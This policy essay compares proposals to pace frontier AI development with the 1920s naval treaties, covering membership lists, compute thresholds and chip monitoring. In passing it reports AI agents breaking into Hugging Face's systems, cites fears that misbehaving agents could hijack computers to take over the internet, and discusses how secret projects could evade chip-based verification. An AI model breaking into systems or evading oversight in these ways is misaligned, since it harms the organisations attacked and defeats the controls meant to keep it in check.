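AI that helps with AI research could change the leader's pace as well as the follower's. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), however, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI did not consider the figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic strong evidence that progress would soon sustain itself. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's programming agent, was doubling every month. Part of that growth could come from researchers using Codex for work they had previously done with ChatGPT.

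At first, using models to help with AI research should favour whoever has the best model and the most chips to run it on. Anthropic argues that more computing power leads to better algorithms, and that this will happen faster as models do more of the research. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation.

Suppose AI help doubles the leader's pace from 14 points a year to 28, while an independent follower stays at 14. After a year, the gap has grown from 8 points to 22. If the leader then halves its pace, both move at 14 points a year and the gap stays at 22. A leader that slows down after an acceleration might therefore still move as fast as it did before the acceleration.

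The leader's advantage is much less secure if the follower can get the same model. Copying a model normally brings the follower only up to the level of the original. But if the model can do AI research, the follower can use it to develop a better one without further copying, so the next lag could be shorter than the last. Renting the model could have some of the same effect, because a Chinese researcher could use it to find bugs or plan experiments without distilling or stealing anything.

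Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take over much or all of it by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secret methods. Leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, and Parrack counts time to improve their security as one of the benefits of pacing. A company that slows down to protect its weights gives up some of its lead, but it has a better chance of keeping the rest than a company that races ahead with poor security and may lose its lead in a single theft.

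A thief would still need chips to use the stolen model. By Parrack's estimate, an American laboratory at full speed would do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with an equally good model, and would soon pull ahead again. At half speed, it would do research at about 0.95 times the Chinese rate, so it might not regain its lead.

### The holiday from battleship building

The naval powers came much closer to a complete stop in building battleships than Amodei proposes for AI, and no outsider overtook them during that time. Countries that bought their battleships from these powers were in the position of a copier. Weak industry kept the Soviet Union from becoming an independent follower, and the peace treaty held Germany back until 1935.

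The outsiders were thus making almost no progress themselves, and a leader can stop completely without being overtaken by followers that slow. Chinese AI companies are improving their models quickly, and no peace treaty forbids them to continue, so the naval holiday offers little reassurance that AI leaders could slow down and stay ahead. Unlike the British gun and armour makers during the holiday, an AI company that slowed its research would also still have customers for its existing models, and could speed up again much more easily.

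## How long a fixed membership list stays complete

A slowdown binds only the companies or countries that agree to it. The argument against choosing them by name runs as follows:

1. A list of named members covers everyone who matters only if the members can spot each newcomer and add it before it matters.
2. In AI, newcomers arrive faster than members can revise an agreement.
3. A fixed list will therefore soon leave out someone important in AI, even though it worked for battleships.

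The first premise is nearly true by definition, though it assumes the newcomer is willing to join. The second is a factual claim, and testing it requires measuring warning time and revision time. Warning time runs from the first visible sign of entry to a product that matters. Revision time runs from the start of talks to the date a change takes effect. A list can stay complete as long as warning time is longer than revision time.

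### Warning time and revision time

Battleships took so long to build that other countries had plenty of warning. The ten navies that followed *Dreadnought* took a median of 38 months from laying the keel to putting the ship into service, and even the fastest, Germany, took 26. For much of that time the hull stood on a slipway. The Washington treaty's members also had to tell one another when they authorised a replacement ship and when they laid its keel, and to report ships their yards were building for non-members.

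A navy could still hide some of what it was building. After the treaty ended, foreign navies knew that Japan was building big ships, but Japan kept the size of the guns on its new battleship *Yamato* secret.

Revising the treaty would have been slow. It had no accession clause, but under Article XXI any member could call a conference if a "change of circumstances" materially affected its security, and the members could then amend the treaty by mutual agreement. The original treaty took effect 21 months after its conference opened. The five delegations signed it in less than three months, and the US Senate gave its consent seven weeks later, according to Foreign Relations of the United States, but the treaty could not take effect until all five governments had ratified it.

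If adding a sixth member had also taken 21 months, and the five powers had started talks when they saw the newcomer's keel, they would have had 17 months to spare with a typical newcomer and 5 months with one as fast as Germany. That margin is comfortable in most cases.

AI newcomers give less warning:

| Newcomer | First visible sign | Product that mattered | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Keel of *Minas Geraes*, April 1907 | In service, April 1910 | 36 months |
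| Germany | Keel of *Gneisenau*, 1935 | In service, May 1938 | about 36 months |
| xAI | Company begins, March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months |
| Moonshot | Raises over $1 billion, early 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | about 17 months |
| Meituan | First LongCat model, September 2025 | Top three on OpenRouter, June 2026 | 9 months |
| Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | The same model, within hours | none |

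Early signs of a new entrant are also less reliable in AI than in battleship building. A keel, once laid, usually became a battleship unless war or a lack of money stopped the work, whereas Inflection raised about $1.5 billion and then gave up. Members that wanted 17 months' warning of the next Moonshot would have to watch every well-funded start-up, and probably invite several that would never matter.

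Revision times vary even more:

| Agreement | Starting point | Agreed or in force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | Conference opens, November 1921 | In force, August 1923 | 21 months |
| British naval agreement with Germany | Hitler rejects the Versailles limits, March 1935 | June 1935 | 3 months |
| White House accord on AI | Amodei's first pacing essay, 12 September 2026 | Signed 29 September 2026 | 17 days |

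The 17 days are an underestimate, because AI companies and the government had been discussing safety rules for months. Even so, the accord shows that companies can sign a voluntary agreement quickly. Legislation is much slower. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act and that even the early measures of 2026 were at least a year behind AI's progress.

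The second premise is therefore true of laws and doubtful for treaties, since 21 months is about as long as the warning that xAI and Moonshot gave. It is mostly false for voluntary agreements, which members could extend to a willing start-up within weeks. But Britain's 1935 agreement with Germany shows a risk of acting quickly. Britain reached it almost three years before *Gneisenau* joined the fleet, but did so by permitting Germany to build.

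### Followers that may not need a seat

Members could safely leave out a newcomer that can only copy them, because it will slow down when they do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to defend a slowdown that covers only the United States, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and weaker models and algorithms to steal. Similarly, the naval powers could leave out Brazil because it could buy a new battleship only from a member's shipyard, and only within the limits the members had set for their own ships.

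This works for a pure copier but is riskier with Moonshot or DeepSeek, because nobody knows how fast they would advance alone. In the earlier example, where the leader halves its pace, suppose members waited to see whether a follower could advance quickly on its own. If it could, they would have about seven months to bring it in before it caught up. That could be long enough for a voluntary agreement, but it is a third of the time the Washington treaty took.

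### Danger at a fixed level

The members can leave a copier out of an agreement only if what matters is who leads. Lifland and colleagues instead define pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. If a capability level is dangerous in itself, everyone who reaches it matters, including copiers and people who download weights. The number of organisations an agreement needs to cover then grows every year, even if the same three companies always lead.

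A navy's strength depended on what its rivals had. By 1922 most of the dreadnoughts owned by countries outside the treaty were old designs, so the five treaty powers had little to fear from them. However, an AI model that can attack a hospital's computers can still do so after someone releases a better model.

Better models can help with defence, though. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

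SaferAI's tests suggest that a follower can be more dangerous than a leader. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best American models on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark.

This objection weakens the case for a short list, but it also gives members a deadline for reaching an agreement. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving agents, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If a leading model reached that level in March 2027, open-weight models with a lag of 4 to 7 months would reach it between July and October. An agreement made before March could delay both, since open-weight developers copy the leading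 model, but a later one could restrain only those who joined it.

### Japan leaves the treaty

Japan, a member rather than a newcomer, ended the Washington treaty by giving notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired for all five powers on 31 December 1936. *Time* reported that the whole world had long expected Japan's withdrawal. In 1930, the members had extended the building holiday to the end of 1936 in Article 1 of the London treaty (the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

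Japan's tonnage ceiling was three-fifths of the American or British one, and many in its navy wanted equality. Adding a sixth member would not have helped settle that dispute. This case suggests that the first question about a membership list is whether its members will stay.

Two years' notice was also short compared with the time it took to respond. Britain began building *King George V* the day after the treaty ended, and the ship joined the fleet nearly six years after Japan gave notice. During the notice period, Britain could design the ship and prepare to build it but could not start construction.

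A company that left an AI agreement could act much sooner, because it would already have the chips, the staff and a leading model, and a final training run takes about three months. Amodei writes in his second essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With gaps that small, a company that quietly broke its promise could take the lead before the others noticed.

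Japan's withdrawal shows that a fixed membership list can fail because a member leaves, not only because a newcomer appears. Newcomers could still do harm. The naval powers faced few of them, so their experience is weak evidence about that risk, and an AI agreement could lose a member and fail to include a newcomer in the same year.

### Lists by name

The Washington treaty named its members, defined the ships it limited by tonnage and gun size, and affected outsiders through rules on the members' shipyards. Governments and AI companies can likewise name members, set a threshold, or work through suppliers.

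Amodei's proposal of September 2026 has three steps, each of which needs a larger group to agree:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
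- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to follow. Elon Musk also said AI development needed to slow down. Neither Altman's promise nor Musk's statement amounts to accepting a particular speed limit.

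Support inside the companies was broader. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief science officer and senior staff at Google. That same month, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States but disagreed about the government's role.

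For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. Banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison fits best when there are few parties, as those treaties had.

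The closest thing to a fixed membership list in AI is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord covers safety practices and does not slow any company down. It is not legally binding, though the government was considering giving it legal force.

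The accord's membership was already incomplete when the companies signed. Its five developers are the same five whose chips Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, when they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. The accord included no Chinese developers. It also left out Amazon, which released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, two months later. Amazon had been making models since 2023, so a lack of warning does not explain its omission.

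A binding pacing agreement would be harder to get than the accord. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

By November, Amodei wanted legislation as well. His second essay proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Such a law does not need to name specific companies, because it can apply to every company that trains a powerful enough model.

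### Lists by threshold

A membership threshold avoids the delay of revising a list for newcomers that a government can regulate. A start-up becomes a member when it crosses the threshold, without negotiations or a vote. Existing laws set the threshold in training compute, at 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which discusses what the disclosure means for international agreements, says the figure includes the later stages of training.

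Epoch AI's estimates for other companies' models point the same way:

| Model | Training operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | not public | no |

The higher threshold would miss all of these models. It might still apply to Anthropic, because Kaplan said "most", so the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The lower threshold would cover GPT-5 but miss Kimi K2.5, which was the best Chinese model on the ECI when it came out.

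When Anthropic supported California's law in 2025, it called a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point. By June 2026 it was recommending 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

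A compute threshold goes out of date because developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A government would then have to lower its threshold tenfold about every two years to keep covering the same capability, which is hard if legislation takes several years. The Washington treaty's limits in tons and inches went out of date more slowly, because no designer could fit 16-inch guns and thick armour on a small ship.

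In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Companies would agree on common loss limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for tracking progress. He also quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

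In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply but warned that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error. A newcomer could therefore stay within a loss limit and still build a very capable model. It could also keep its loss secret more easily than it could hide a data centre.

Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring capability more directly, for example with the ECI and some private benchmarks, and letting outside testers examine models before release. This approach would also cover efficient newcomers, but only in countries that could compel them to give the testers access.

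A government could also set its threshold by a company's total computing instead of a single training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their chip use and publish audited figures, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, pacing cuts the share of computing that goes to improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. Final training runs take only about a tenth to a quarter of research computing, so a company would find it harder to keep its total use below a threshold than a single run. But it could move work to a friendly newcomer's computers, and Dean and Larsen list work on outside computers among the loopholes that worry them most.

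### Lists by supplier

Few companies supply advanced chips, and new ones rarely join them. Huawei, the most visible newcomer, is still far behind Nvidia. A list of chip suppliers could probably stay complete for years, as a list of armour makers could before 1914.

Suppliers also see an AI newcomer early, because it has to order or rent chips before it can train a large model. At a quarter of an H100's rated speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts three months needs about 51,000 of them:

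10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.25 × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 51,000 H100s

That is about 3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and an order of that size would be hard to miss. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 5,100 chips, and a developer willing to wait a year could do it with 1,300.

Kaplan's disclosure therefore worried people who want to verify agreements by monitoring chips. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would make advances in training methods public while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to use them. In the same discussion, the user 2001zhaozhao concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

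Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the newest methods would cut this to about 10²⁶. If so, a secret project using that much compute would still need tens of thousands of chips to finish within a few months. Both numbers are guesses, but the point is sound. Monitoring chips works for capabilities that take a lot of compute, though improving methods shorten the time it works.

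Nvidia is the only chip company in the White House accord, and signing did not oblige it to refuse chips to developers outside the accord. The American government can control suppliers through export rules, which already restrict sales and rentals to Chinese companies. It uses this power to hold back China, but under a pacing agreement it would need to restrict American companies too.

### Three newcomers

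The three methods give quite different results for a funded American start-up, a Chinese follower and someone who downloads weights:

| Newcomer | List by name | Compute threshold | Chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up like xAI in 2023 | Missed until the members add it | Covered once a run is large enough | Visible when it orders chips |
| Follower like Moonshot | Missed unless China cooperates | Kimi K2.5 was below both thresholds | Restricted, but may have Chinese or older chips |
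| User of downloaded weights | Missed | Missed, because someone else did the training | Missed, because about twenty H100s are enough |

A fixed list would work worst for a start-up, but its members would usually still have more than a year to invite the company. An American company also has reasons to accept an invitation from its own government. A threshold in law would remove the need for an invitation.

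Moonshot is a harder case because its membership depends on consent. A longer warning time would not help, since everyone in the industry has known about the company for years. Amodei leaves China to his third step, which he thinks may be much harder than the others. After the US and Chinese governments met in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which at least provides a channel for talks. Without an agreement, chip controls can slow Moonshot down but cannot make it follow the members' rules.

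No list can include everyone who might download a model, and waiting for them to appear would be pointless, so the members would have to deal with the developers that publish the weights. Near the frontier, there are far fewer of these developers than downloaders, chiefly Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon. The United States could regulate Amazon, but it would again need China's agreement for the other three.
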